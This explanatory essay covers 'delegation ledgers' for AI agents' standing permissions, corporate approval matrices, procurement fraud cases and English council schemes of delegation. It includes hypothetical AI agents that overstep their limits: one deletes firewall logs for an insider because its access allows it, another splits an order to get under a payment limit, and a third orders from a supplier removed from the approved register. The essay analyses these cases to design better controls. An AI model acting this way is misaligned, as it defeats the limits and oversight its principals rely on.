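# Delegation ledgers: a running record of the authority a principal has given to AI

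## What a delegation ledger is

A delegation ledger is a running record of all the standing permissions under which AI systems may decide or act for a person or an organisation. Suppose that in March the owner of a small firm changes a setting in her accounting software to let an AI agent pay supplier invoices of up to £500 without asking her. Over the next year she also lets the agent renew software subscriptions, refund customers, reorder stock and answer routine email. She sets some of these permissions in other programs, types others into a chat window, and accepts a few that arrive as defaults in a software update. The following March her accountant asks what the agent may spend, and since when. For the invoices alone, she has to remember that the permission exists, find the program that holds it, and check whether anyone has changed the limit. A ledger would show the date, the limit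 and any later changes in one entry.

Keeping records of delegated authority is older than AI. Companies keep tables of which employee may approve what, and English councils publish the decisions their officers may take. The versions for AI agents date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and most are still proposals.

### Principals, standing grants and approvals

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for and whose authority it uses. In the example, that is the firm's owner. Computer security specialists use the word more broadly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on keeping agents within bounds, counts users, agents and services all as principals. In the narrower sense, also used in the law of agency, the AI system is never the principal. According to *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by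 Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, this is because an automated system has no authority of its own and can use only what someone with the right to act has passed to it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) works out what such a transfer involves when a private individual lets an AI agent use her online account. She can withdraw the permission, and she remains the party to the contract with the platform. The agent may do only what her account already allows, so she cannot pass on a right that she lacks.

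A standing grant is permission to decide a class of matters from now on, whereas an approval covers a single act. If the agent shows the owner a £430 invoice from her printer and she clicks "pay", she has approved only that payment. If she tells the agent to pay any supplier invoice up to £500, she has authorised it to pay invoices she has not seen, some from suppliers she has not yet met, until the permission expires or she withdraws it. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction. For them, a grant delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, while an approval is an explicit confirmation that lets one sensitive operation through or widens the grant. Their grants belong to a task, though, and a standing grant can outlast any number of tasks.

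Duration alone can decide whether a permission is an approval or a standing grant. Vahtras (2026), writing as head of Estonia's e-Residency programme in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, imagines permissions that last for one transaction, a day or the length of a contract. A permission for one transaction is an approval and doesn't belong in a ledger, while one for the length of a contract clearly does. A day's permission to order goods is a short-lived standing grant, and whether to record it depends on how much the agent could do in a day.

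In practice, people gradually move from approvals to standing grants. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each step, or the user can turn on automatic approval. Turning it on replaces a series of approvals with a standing grant, even if the user doesn't think of it that way. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's own study of millions of interactions, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they had not simply stopped watching. These figures come from programming, where a user can often undo a bad edit, so they may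 not apply to people whose agents pay bills.

### Authority, technical permission and autonomy level

The owner's instruction about invoices combines things that a ledger has to keep separate. The agent's authority is what she has given it the right to do, which is to pay supplier invoices up to £500. Its technical permission is what its accounts and tools make possible. If its bank login has a limit of £10,000, the agent can pay a £9,000 invoice but has no right to. Its autonomy level is how independently it may use its authority. It might prepare each payment for her to release, pay on its own when an invoice matches an order, or pay every invoice up to £500 and report at the end of the week.

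Holmström (2026) makes the same separation in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, using a customer billing desk as the example. An agent there might have authority to send a standard reply about an invoice's status, but not to waive a fee without human approval. Its technical permission might be read-only access to invoices or write access to account fields. Autonomy has three tiers: "advisory", where the agent drafts and a human acts; "conditional automation", where the agent acts if specified checks pass; and "delegated execution", where it completes a defined class of routine cases without prior approval. Holmström treats each move up a tier as a new authorisation decision. By that standard, the firm's owner makes a new authorisation decision when she stops reviewing payments before they go out, even though the £500 has not changed.

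An autonomy level applies to a grant, not to an agent as a whole. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), contract advice from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that one agent may have different levels for different tasks. An entry reading "invoice agent: autonomous" would therefore tell the accountant very little.

Some writers merge authority with technical permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) defines an agent's authority as its permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact, together with any right to represent or commit the organisation. It defines autonomy separately, as the degree to which the agent itself determines how to pursue an objective. This definition of authority is convenient for engineers, who can configure permissions directly, but it makes it harder to name the case where an agent has wider access than anyone intended.

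The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its access allows it to, although nobody had given it authority over them.

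Bucci and Lu explain why the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do matters more with software than with staff. An employee who holds a key understands that it doesn't give them permission to open every door. In an automated system, only explicit checks keep ability and permission apart, and where the checks are missing the system acts up to the limit of what it can do. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, therefore advises companies to distinguish system access from actual authority and to back written instructions with technical safeguards. A ledger is a written instrument, so it restrains an agent only if someone connects it to the systems where the agent works. Without that connection, an agent with a £500 limit in the ledger could still use the bank login to pay £9,000.

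### Four records that a ledger resembles

A firm that uses agents probably already keeps some records about them. The table shows which questions about the invoice agent can be answered from each of the four records that people most easily mistake for a ledger.

| Record | A question the owner can answer from it | A question she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Action log (what an agent did) | Did the agent pay the printer £430 on 4 May? | May it pay the printer again tomorrow? |
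| Agent inventory (which agents exist) | Is the invoice agent still running? | What else may it do besides paying invoices? |
| Permission list (what accounts can reach) | Can its bank login send £9,000? | Did she mean it to? |
| Policy (what may be granted in general) | May staff let agents make payments at all? | Has anyone done so, and up to what sum? |

An action log records only what an agent has done, so it doesn't show authority the agent hasn't used yet. If the owner allows refunds in June and the first refund goes out in December, the log won't show that power for six months. Even for acts that did happen, Bucci and Lu note, an auditor may be able to see that something occurred but not whether it fitted the delegation behind it. They want logs to include the authority for each action as well. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agent logs can be very large, repetitive and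 loosely structured, and that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate.

An agent inventory is the record most similar to a delegation ledger and the easiest to confuse with one. Fabiano (2026) distinguishes the two in *Agentic Delegation Records*, an online tool for recording what agents may do. He says an inventory shows which agents are running and whether someone has approved them. His records have a row for each delegated capability, so an agent that consults data, sends messages and makes commitments takes up three rows, each with its own limit, risk and human check. If the principal widens one capability, someone has to redo that row. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a more detailed inventory, a trusted registry that binds each agent to authorised roles and that staff periodically compare with the agents actually running. That helps,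 but a reader still cannot tell from a role such as "purchasing agent" whether the limit is £500 or £50,000.

A permission list can stay the same while the grant it records decays. *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, a legal article by Wee, describes a hypothetical agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. At first the agent checks a live register of suppliers before each order. An update meant to reduce delays then lets it rely on the approval status it stored when each supplier joined. A supplier later fails due diligence and is removed from the register, but the agent still places a £40,000 order with it. The account, credentials and spending limit are the same before and after the update, so comparing the two permission lists would not reveal that the business had lost a safeguard it relied on when it gave the authority.

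A policy is too general to serve as a delegation ledger. Coney's *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms* describes an investor who asks firms in a questionnaire which AI systems are involved in their investment process and who signs off on what those systems produce. Coney observes that a policy can repeatedly require human oversight without specifying who provides it. The World Economic Forum's scheme also separates policy from record, with one set of guidelines for the whole enterprise and a separate authorisation record for each deployment. A policy is still worth having beside a ledger, because without one nobody can tell whether a recorded grant of authority was proper.

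### Why minor grants call for a single record

The firm's owner in the example had a reason for each small permission and would probably give it again, but she approved them one at a time, and nobody approved the total. A limit of £500 per invoice does not limit total spending. An agent that pays ten £500 invoices every working day spends £1.25 million in a year of 250 working days. Grants also combine. If one lets the agent add new suppliers and another lets it pay them, the agent can create a payee and send it money, two powers that many firms deliberately split between two employees. Bucci and Lu make the general point about automated pipelines that every component can stay within its own authority and the whole can still produce an outcome that no component was designed to produce. In a larger organisation, the grants also come from different departments, so the finance manager may never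 hear what sales allowed.

Holmström describes how an agent's authority can grow within a single workflow. At the billing desk, the agent first retrieves account history and drafts replies, and a human decides what leaves the organisation. Then someone adds a button that sends the draft in one click. Someone else gives the agent write access to case fields, or lets it close a narrow class of "routine" tickets. Each step saves time, and none looks like a transfer of authority. Organisations may keep expanding an agent's authority "through local optimization while believing that they are only improving efficiency". Tools that let staff build automations without writing code make this easier, because an employee can give an agent the right to send messages or trigger actions without recognising it as delegation.

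The article is conceptual, the billing desk is an illustration, and there are no figures on how often an AI's authority expands unnoticed. The experiment it relies on most, in which management consultants used the AI model GPT-4, showed that a system can do well on one task and badly on a similar-looking one. That is a good reason to worry about unnoticed expansion, but it doesn't show how often it happens. The Claude Code figures come closer because they show people giving an agent more freedom as they get used to it, but they cover only individuals and one kind of work.

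Holmström's remedy is a "delegation contract", an internal record of what one agent may do in one workflow. It would catch the one-click button but would not show the total authority granted. A firm with forty workflows would have forty contracts, and a manager would have to read them all to learn that agents in six departments can each commit money to the same supplier. A fair objection to a central record is that the manager of a workflow knows it best and a central copy may fall out of date. Holmström gives the contract to that manager for much the same reason. A ledger can partly meet this objection by holding one line per grant and pointing to the fuller record elsewhere, but somebody still has to keep the lines current.

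*Provable Authority* (2026) goes further and proposes using the central record to enforce limits. Its protocol for checking who may make commitments on an organisation's behalf puts human delegates and AI agents under the same versioned record of authority. The system checks an action against per-transaction and aggregate limits before the agent can carry it out. With an aggregate limit, the owner could cap invoice payments at, say, £5,000 a month, whereas separate £500 permissions would not limit the total.

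A delegation ledger need not record every use of AI. Holmström exempts brainstorming, editing and one-off drafting, as long as the user substantially reviews the result and no organisational authority changes hands. A use belongs in the ledger if its output can become an act of the organisation without substantial human rework. An agent that sends replies to a supplier would therefore be recorded, but one that only suggests them would not.

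"Delegation ledger" is a description, not an established term, and the idea appears under other names. These include Holmström's delegation contract, the World Economic Forum's "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", Coney's "decision-rights register", Fabiano's delegation records and Wee's "mandate record". Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, an individual's draft with no standing as an internet standard, proposes a "delegation receipt" that the user signs before the agent acts and that then goes into a log nobody can rewrite. One record covers a workflow for Holmström, a deployment for the World Economic Forum and a single capability for Fabiano. Any of these records could supply entries for a ledger, but a collection of them is a ledger only if the principal can find in it every standing grant now in force, along with changes and withdrawals.

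## Corporate delegation-of-authority matrices

Many organisations already keep something close to a ledger for their human staff. A delegation-of-authority matrix is a table of who may approve what, up to which limit. In autumn 2024 the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, and the accounting firm EY surveyed the association's member companies about theirs. *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 79% of the 207 that answered had a formal policy with approval limits, and another 11% had an informal one. A little over half of the policies combined a written memo with the table. Companies that join a governance association probably keep better records than most.

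### From the board to the purchasing desk

The board first chooses which decisions to keep, called reserved matters, and delegates the rest to committees, executives and their staff. A single document often lists both, as in Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals' *Scheme of Reservation and Delegation* (2025), from an NHS hospital trust in England. In Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Reservation of Powers to the Board and Scheme of Delegation* (2025), one reserved matter is approving or amending the scheme itself, so managers cannot raise their own limits.

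Below the board, money does most of the sorting. Universities and public bodies often publish their tables (English councils have a legal duty to list the powers they delegate). These rows come from UConn, the University of Connecticut:

| Contract value | Post that may approve | Contracts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Category manager, University Business Services | Any goods or services |
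| Under $50,000 | Director, University Business Services | Any goods or services |
| Under $250,000 | Associate vice president for financial operations and controller | Those supporting operations under the controller |
| Under $500,000 | Associate vice president for University Business Services | Any goods or services |

In one delegation matrix, a category manager can approve an $8,000 contract for laboratory stools. A $30,000 contract goes to the director, and a $300,000 contract goes to the associate vice president for business services. Contracts of $1 million or more may first need the trustees' approval. The controller's limit is five times the director's but covers only the controller's own operations, so each row has to state which contracts it covers as well as a dollar limit. According to a note to the table, the director and the category manager hold their authority by sub-delegation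 from a more senior official.

Some rows don't state a sum of money. At the University of Pittsburgh, the director of athletics has authority over matters such as employing coaches, arranging competitions and agreeing sponsorship. This authority is dated 1 October 2019 and comes from the chancellor and the bylaws. It doesn't cover buying goods and services or hiring anyone who isn't a coach, and the director may delegate only part of it.

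The final approver may also be outside the organisation. Under the *Summary of Financial Delegated Limits* (2024) of NHSBT, England's blood donation service, the chief digital and information officer may approve up to £100,000 of spending on "technology". Requests for more go to a team at the health department. Spending of any amount on "digital" goes to the same team, so a manager has to classify a project before she knows who may approve it. A draft for 2026–27 would also require NHSBT to send every proposal for new policy to the health department and the Treasury.

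### Rules behind the limits

Readers need to know what a limit applies to. UW-Whitewater's *Delegation of Authority FAQs*, from a campus of the University of Wisconsin, explains that its limits apply to each contract, not to the whole year. A limit on each transaction does not cap the total a person can approve. An IT manager at a hospital trust in Essex could approve invoices of up to £7,500, and according to BBC News' *Former NHS manager defrauded Mid Essex NHS Trust out of £800k*, every false invoice he sent from his two companies was below that figure. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Senior IT manager sentenced for £800,000 fraud against NHS and HMRC* (2021) puts the total at £806,229.80 over seven years, for goods and services that nobody supplied. Suspicion arose only when the trust compared its payroll and payment records with the national register of companies. A court jailed him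 for five years and four months.

A limit on the total would have stopped him much sooner. Fort Worth, Texas, has such a limit for payments made without a purchase order. Once the whole city has spent more than $3,000 with a supplier in a fiscal year, an assistant city manager must approve any further payment of this kind, according to the City of Fort Worth's *PeopleSoft Procurement Software Audit*. Applying the rule requires knowing what every department has paid that supplier, so it works only where one system holds all the payments.

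Organisations that set limits per transaction usually ban splitting, or dividing one purchase into smaller ones to stay under a limit. Auditors look for payments that seem to belong together, which suggest a split but don't prove one. Prince George's County Council's *Purchasing Card Program* (2025), an audit in Maryland, counted 123 possible split purchases on staff payment cards in one fiscal year and examined 13 of them.

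Joint approval guards against one person acting alone. Emory University's *Campus Life Division Security Matrix* has an "x" under each position whose approval is required. A requisition, or request to buy, needs two approvals even below $1,500, and a recruitment action needs three. An invoice that the division pays directly needs only one.

Most of these tables attach authority to a post instead of a person. Department of Justice Canada's *Report on the Audit of the Delegation of Financial Authorities* (2014), for example, describes authority delegated to positions in line with the department's structure. The table then does not need rewriting whenever somebody leaves, but a newcomer may acquire authority that nobody has judged her fit to hold. Under the University at Buffalo's stricter draft policy, *Approval Authority for 30 Day Review* (2019), a replacement does not inherit the previous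 holder's approvals. Someone has to delegate them again, and departments must recertify every delegation each year.

A deputy who signs for a manager on two weeks' leave needs that authority only for those two weeks. Illinois purchasing rules for public universities, published by the state's General Assembly, require every written delegation to specify its duration and whether the holder may delegate further. A written end date means the deputy's authority lapses even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

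The rules on sub-delegation vary. UW-Whitewater forbids sub-delegating the authority to sign contracts. OIST's *CEO/President's Delegation of Authority*, from a graduate university in Okinawa, permits sub-delegation unless the original delegation rules it out, but anyone below vice president must first ask the person who delegated to them. Nobody there may pass on more authority than they hold, or pass any to someone with a related conflict of interest.

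### Ten years of orders under $250,000

*Investigation into the awarding of RTA and RMS contracts* (2023), by the anti-corruption commission of New South Wales, Australia (ICAC), shows that many of these rules can fail together. Over nearly ten years, two project managers at the state's roads agency awarded at least A$38.6 million of work, mostly on traffic cameras and truck inspection sites, to contractors who gave them cash, cars and free building work in return.

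The agency's written rules clearly required one written quote for a construction job above $5,000, three for a job above $50,000, and a public tender for a job above $250,000. Two manuals banned splitting jobs, which ICAC illustrates with a $280,000 job cut in two to avoid a public tender. One of the managers split jobs in this way. He told friendly contractors what to quote and asked other firms for higher dummy quotes, so that the file held the required three. Between February and June 2013, one firm received five purchase orders worth $987,635 in total. In another case, he awarded a firm two orders of $179,500 each on the same day.

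Adding up the orders could have revealed the pattern, and ICAC concludes that a proper analysis of spending might have exposed the scheme sooner. Totaling orders by supplier, as in Fort Worth, would have revealed only part of the scheme, because contractors set up additional companies at the manager's request.

The delegations were out of date. Until April 2017, officers in other parts of the agency held the authority to approve tenders for minor infrastructure work. It appears that for seven and a half years nobody in the managers' own division held it, and people there approved the contracts anyway. ICAC attributes this to a failure to update the delegations after reorganisations, to oversight that concentrated on projects above $2 million, and to officers who did not understand which approvals they needed. Such misunderstanding may be common. Companies in the 2024 survey named insufficient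 training more often than any other challenge, according to EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*. Only 40% regularly trained staff on changes to the policy, or about 35% by Morrison's account of the same survey.

Even approval from the right officer could be a weak check, since some officers signed without looking at the bids. In August 2017 one of the corrupt managers approved a $48,000 order that the other had created, based on a single quote. With tax the price exceeded $50,000, so the job needed three quotes, but nobody queried it.

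The two men also helped to set up a panel of preferred suppliers that included companies paying them. The agency expected to give the panel more than $6 million of work, but its delegations manual did not name anyone who could approve the panel, because creating one involved no spending. A table organised by sums of money can easily omit decisions that determine who will receive the money later.

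The agency dismissed both men in 2019, and the state recovered $4.685 million from them, compared with benefits of at least about $7.5 million. Cases like this reach an anti-corruption commission because they are extreme, so they show how a matrix can fail but not how often.

### Giving an AI agent a row

Companies already sell software that adds AI agents to the matrix. *Delegation of Authority DoA and SOX Compliance Management Software Platform*, a promotional article on the insurance news site Coverager, advertises a product called Aptly with which organisations can "assign authority to agents just like they do to people". *Building a Delegation of Authority Matrix for Agentic Agents and Humans*, also on Coverager, suggests requiring human review of claims above set amounts and recording which human passed authority to the agent. Neither article reports results, so they show only that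 vendors are attempting this. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of matrix, based on thirty interviews with executives. Its AI Decision Matrix helps leaders choose how people and AI should share decisions, which they would do before drawing up a table of authority, not instead of it.

Software can enforce some rules without relying on anyone to remember them. For example, a payment system can refuse an order above the agent's limit or reject the agent's credentials after an end date. But these checks work only if they are programmed correctly. The Government of Canada's *Follow-up audit on the testing of Delegation of Authority* reports that a department had to fix a bug in its accounting software that allowed the training validity date to be left blank.

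Treating agents "just like" people is harder to defend when something goes wrong. The roads agency could dismiss its managers, the state could recover money from them, and a court could jail the hospital's IT manager. An AI agent has no job, savings or liberty to lose. The threat of punishment presumably restrains many employees, which is part of why an organisation can leave some rules as sentences in a manual. But it didn't stop any of these three men for years, so its absence may matter less than it seems. A company can keep some of this deterrent by making the holder of a named post accountable for each agent. That person would need enough time and information to notice what the agent is doing.

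The ban on splitting purchases also depends on human judgement. The roads agency's manual forbade several small transactions where there ought to be only one, and an employee usually knows which purchases belong together. An agent could split an order without meaning to cheat. If the payment system rejects an order for $280,000 but accepts one for $140,000, the agent can complete the task by placing two smaller orders. The ban therefore needs to become a rule that software can check, such as a cap on total spending by project and by month, and someone has to define a project in terms the software can apply.

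Speed makes per-transaction limits much weaker. The hospital's IT manager needed seven years to take £806,229.80 with a limit of £7,500. An agent that approved one invoice a minute at that limit would pay out the same sum in under two hours. Yearly recertification and monthly spending reviews would both come far too late. Only a cap on the total, enforced before each payment, limits the loss at that speed.

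Joint approval works when the approvers can fail independently. The two managers defeated it by colluding. If the approvers were two agents built on the same AI model, it might fail without collusion, because a forged invoice that deceives one could well deceive the other. If a company assigned both approvals in Emory's table to copies of one agent, its protection would be closer to that of one approval than two.

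An agent also has no post in the ordinary sense. The row may say "invoice agent" for years while the supplier replaces the model several times. Under the rule in Buffalo's draft, each new model would count as a new holder, and someone would have to delegate the authority again. That is the safer reading, but if the supplier updated the model every month, managers would have to renew the delegation every month and would be tempted to approve the renewals without checking them.

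All these tables also rely on a single organisation, or at least one known chain of command. OIST can forbid people to delegate more authority than they hold because everyone in the chain answers to the same president. NHSBT's outside approvers fit into its table because the health department is above it in a settled hierarchy. If a company's purchasing agent asks another company's agent to find a supplier and place the order, no single matrix covers both. The small firm's owner has a similar problem with her own agents, because none of the providers whose programs hold her permissions can limit what her agents spend through the others.

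## Schemes of delegation in English councils

Companies can choose whether to keep a delegation matrix, but each English council must maintain a list of the powers that its officers, the paid staff who work for the elected councillors, may use on its behalf. A council's scheme of delegation is therefore the closest existing thing to a compulsory delegation ledger, although it records authority given to people, not AI.

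The courts normally expect a public body to carry out its statutory functions itself unless a statute allows it to delegate them. Section 101 of the *Local Government Act 1972* allows a council to arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority to carry out its functions, unless another provision rules this out. A committee may then delegate a function to a sub-committee or an officer, unless the council directs otherwise. Only the council itself may set a rate, which is a local property tax.

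A council that delegates a power also keeps it. Councillors who let the head of planning decide applications can still decide one themselves, just as the small firm's owner can still pay an invoice after handing invoices to an agent. *Reviewing schemes of delegation* (2023), guidance for English councils from the Centre for Governance and Scrutiny (CfGS), warns that a scheme becomes "essentially meaningless" if the cabinet keeps stepping in unpredictably to take decisions that belong to officers, because nobody can tell from the scheme who will decide.

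### The list that anyone may inspect

Section 100G of the *Local Government Act 1972* requires a principal council (roughly, any council above parish level) to keep a list of the powers that its officers may exercise "for the time being", with the title of the officer who may exercise each one. Anyone may inspect the list at the council's offices. The council can leave out a power given to an officer for a specified period of six months or less.

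The list therefore puts standing grants from every department in one place, which the small firm's owner could not do for her agents. But the law does not require a council to give the date of a grant, its financial limit or the version it replaced, and a council can overwrite an old entry and still comply. If an officer refused a resident a licence two years ago, the list shows who may refuse one today but may not show who could at the time.

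The six-month exception means a council doesn't have to rewrite its list whenever someone covers for a colleague on leave. The section doesn't deal with a council that repeatedly renews a five-month arrangement. The exception would be a poor rule for AI agents, because an agent can do far more in six months than a stand-in officer can. It is more important to record a three-week grant to pay any supplier any amount than a permanent grant to renew one £20 subscription.

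There is another gap when two councils share a service. Under section 101, one council can arrange for a neighbouring council to carry out a function, and the neighbour's officers may then do the work. Section 100G covers powers that officers "of the council" can exercise, so on its wording the first council's list need not mention the arrangement. The list could be complete and still not show who decides a resident's case. The owner of the small firm has a similar difficulty when one provider's agent hands work to another provider's agent.

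Parliament gives some of the powers in a scheme directly to a "proper officer", whom the council designates. CfGS points out that councils sometimes treat these like delegated powers, although councillors hold no responsibility for them. A reader who mistook one for a delegation would wrongly assume that councillors could take it back.

### An entry from Leeds

The planning entry in Leeds City Council's scheme, as it stood in early 2008, shows how much detail a single power can need. The table gives a shortened version of the entry's terms, which the judge Wyn Williams (2010) set out in *Technoprint Plc & Anor v Leeds City Council & Anor*.

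| Part of the entry | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Holder | Chief Planning Officer |
| Power | To decide all planning applications, apart from the exceptions below |
| Onward delegation | To principal planning officers |
| Exceptions that depend on a fact | The ward councillor or the chair of the area committee asks in writing, within 21 days and with planning reasons, for a panel of councillors to decide; approval would reverse a panel's earlier decision; approval would conflict with an objection from a statutory technical consultee; the applicant is a councillor, a senior officer or an officer who handles planning |
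| Exceptions that depend on judgement | The proposal departs significantly from the development plan; it differs materially from the council's planning guidance; it is a major development that would have a significant impact on local communities; the Chief Planning Officer thinks it too significant or sensitive for an officer |

A clerk could check most of the factual exceptions from the file, but the other exceptions depend on the opinion of the officer whose authority is in question. Under the scheme, ten or more homes counted as a major development, so an officer with an application for 12 flats had to judge whether they would have a significant impact on local communities. If he concluded that they would, he could no longer decide the application.

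Courts have had to decide how much weight to give an officer's own reading of the limits on their authority. In *Carlton-Conway* (2002), which Wyn Williams discusses at length, a planning officer in the London borough of Harrow approved an extension to a house joined to the objector's. He could approve it over a written objection only if it did not conflict with the council's policies. The Court of Appeal held that he had exceeded his powers. Because neither the policies nor the facts were clear, the only rational course was to send the application to a committee.

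In *Springhall* (2006), an objector in Richmond upon Thames tried to extend the Harrow ruling into a general duty to refer doubtful cases to councillors. The Court of Appeal refused, fearing that objectors would routinely bring two challenges, one to the officer's right to decide and another to the decision itself. The Richmond officer had also written a reasoned report at the time, whereas there was no evidence from the time of how the Harrow officer had approached the question. Together, the cases give officers considerable room to judge the limits of their own authority, provided the judgement is rational.

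CfGS warns that a list of powers so detailed that it leaves little room for professional judgement or political oversight will lead to poor decisions, and that a perfunctory and vague scheme "presents obvious risks". It prefers a permissive framework with principles that officers and councillors both understand. This advice comes from people who work with councils, and CfGS doesn't measure how either kind of scheme performs.

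The advice is also written for human officers. CfGS expects an officer to notice when a decision within their powers is politically contentious and, on rare occasions, to decline to take it, but admits that councils cannot always rely on this. An AI agent may lack this sense of local politics or apply it unevenly, so an entry for an agent probably has to spell out more than one for an experienced planner. Words such as "significant" would be a particular problem, because the agent would be deciding for itself how far its authority went.

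Money limits are easier to state but need regular review because inflation makes them out of date. CfGS gives the example of a large council whose officers may decide on spending of up to £500,000, and suggests that £50,000 is more likely in a small one.

### Passing power down and recording its use

Chief officers usually hold the delegated powers, but they can't take every decision themselves. They pass powers to more junior officers who have the right skills and are closer to the people affected, which CfGS calls the cascade principle. Section 101 sets out how a function moves from council to committee and from committee to officer, but it doesn't expressly provide for one officer to pass it to another. Councils provide for that in their own rules, often through a local "scheme of nomination". CfGS says that councils must clearly record each nomination, and some may require the senior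 officer to write, date and sign it. The senior officer can take the power back at any time.

A nomination is a standing grant, so a delegation ledger would include it. If a council keeps nominations in a separate document, the public list may name only the chief officer. Anyone checking whether a junior officer had authority then needs both documents, and both have to be up to date.

Councils must also record some of the decisions that officers take. Regulation 7 of *The Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014* requires a written record from the officer who made the decision. The duty took effect on 6 August 2014 with little fanfare, to judge by Nearly Legal's *Reasons, reasons, reasons* (2014), a post on a housing law blog whose writer had missed it until a Twitter user pointed it out. As CfGS summarises the rule, it covers decisions that the council or a committee would otherwise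 have taken and that have one of these effects:

- granting a permission or licence
- affecting an individual's rights
- awarding a contract, or spending money, in a way that materially affects the council's finances

Hartlepool Borough Council's public web page, *Officer delegated decisions*, describes the second of these as a decision that "affects the life of an individual". That is a different test, since moving a bus stop can affect someone's life without affecting their rights. Officers who followed the web page would record more decisions than the regulation requires.

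A record of this kind is closer to an action log than to a ledger, although it includes reasons, which most logs lack. Buckinghamshire Fire and Rescue Service's *The Openess of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014 Officer Decisions* (2025) is a blank form for decisions under one section of the fire services legislation. It has columns for the date, the decision, the reasons and any rejected alternatives, but none for the delegation that allowed the officer to decide. To check that, an auditor would have to search the scheme for the right entry as it stood on that date, and section 100G doesn't require a council to keep old versions of its list.

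Each council usually defines a material effect on its finances in its constitution, the document that sets out how it runs. CfGS gives £100,000 as an example. With that threshold, an officer could award ten £90,000 contracts, £900,000 in total, and the spending rule might not require a record of any of them. The hospital IT manager in Essex exploited the same weakness.

CfGS says that councils usually gather the remaining delegated decisions into a monthly or quarterly digest, and that they should share it with councillors and publish it. A councillor who reads the digest could notice ten similar contracts with one supplier and ask about them. Like an action log, though, a digest leaves out powers that officers have not yet used.

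Councils also disagree with the government about which decisions these rules cover. In most councils, a leader and cabinet handle general business (executive functions), while the full council and its committees handle matters such as planning and licensing. According to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, councils must follow regulations from 2012 for executive decisions and the 2014 regulations for the rest, and the two sets are inconsistent. The government department responsible insisted that regulation 7 applied only to non-executive decisions. The site also reported that Geoff Wild, then Kent County Council's director of law and governance, told the department that the regulation's wording covered both. Until somebody settles the point, an officer has to classify a decision before knowing how to record it, much as NHSBT's managers have to classify a project.

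### A scheme that councillors agreed by conduct

The Leeds planning entry came before the High Court because councillors had never passed a resolution adopting the whole scheme of delegation. The constitution Leeds adopted in December 2001 provided that the annual meeting of councillors would "agree the scheme of delegation". Anderson explains in *The art of delegation*, a barrister's account of the case, that a reorganisation in 2003 abolished the post of director of planning and environment and moved its planning powers to a new chief planning and development services officer. Councillors approved amendments to the constitution that year, and afterwards they voted only on further changes.

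On 7 February 2008 David Jones, a principal planning officer, gave permission for a developer to demolish a workshop in Morley, a town in the Leeds council area, and build 12 flats. The company Technoprint and one of the objectors, Mark Snee, asked the court to quash the permission. They argued that the rule required an express vote on the entire scheme every year, and that without that vote there was no valid scheme and Jones had no power to decide. Leeds told the court that thousands of decisions might be open to challenge if the scheme fell.

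Wyn Williams rejected the argument in December 2009. He gave "agree" its ordinary meaning, which includes agreement by words or conduct. The councillors had agreed the scheme by voting on amendments and continuing to work under the rest of it. He added that he would have let the past decisions stand even if the scheme had been invalid. According to the Estates Gazette law report *Technoprint plc and another v Leeds City Council*, his reasons were that nobody could have doubted that Leeds was delegating widely to officers, that anyone who read the constitution would have known the current scheme, and that people with an interest had had ample opportunity to object. Anderson thinks that a successful challenge soon after the scheme began might have made decisions vulnerable.

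Leeds escaped largely because its scheme was accurate. When the planning post disappeared, councillors updated the entry, whereas the roads agency in New South Wales did not update its record after its own reorganisations. A court can uphold an accurate, public record even if it was approved carelessly, at least when rejecting it would unsettle thousands of past decisions.

Under the judgment, councillors in Leeds could skip the annual vote without any legal consequence, even though it was the only occasion on which the council's own rules told them to consider the whole scheme. The court treated continued use of the scheme as consent. It was interpreting one word in one council's rules, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a firm's owner never looks at her agents' permissions, but it illustrates how easily a yearly review becomes optional. A principal who wants the review to matter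 needs to attach a consequence to missing it, such as the expiry of any grant she hasn't confirmed by the due date.

The scheme was valid, but in March 2010 the same judge quashed the permission for the flats because no reasonable council would have granted it on those terms. One condition required the developer to provide extra green space, and nobody had worked out how. A technical officer had asked for a site investigation of land contamination before any decision. Two days before the permission, the case officer, Richard Smith, asked her whether he could make the investigation a condition instead. She agreed because the application had to be decided by Thursday, though she would have preferred the investigation first.

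Snee could not tell from the scheme who would decide the application, either. He emailed Smith on 18 and 28 January 2008 to ask whether it would be an officer or a panel of councillors, and got no clear answer until the afternoon of the decision. Tom Leadley, a councillor, wrote at Snee's request to ask for a panel. The council stamped the letter as received on 6 February, but said that no officer who knew about the application saw it before Jones approved the flats the next day. The judge called Smith's emails misleading, but found that the council had no legal duty to answer accurately. Under the scheme an officer might decide the application, but whether one would do so depended on the exceptions, and therefore on officers' judgement.

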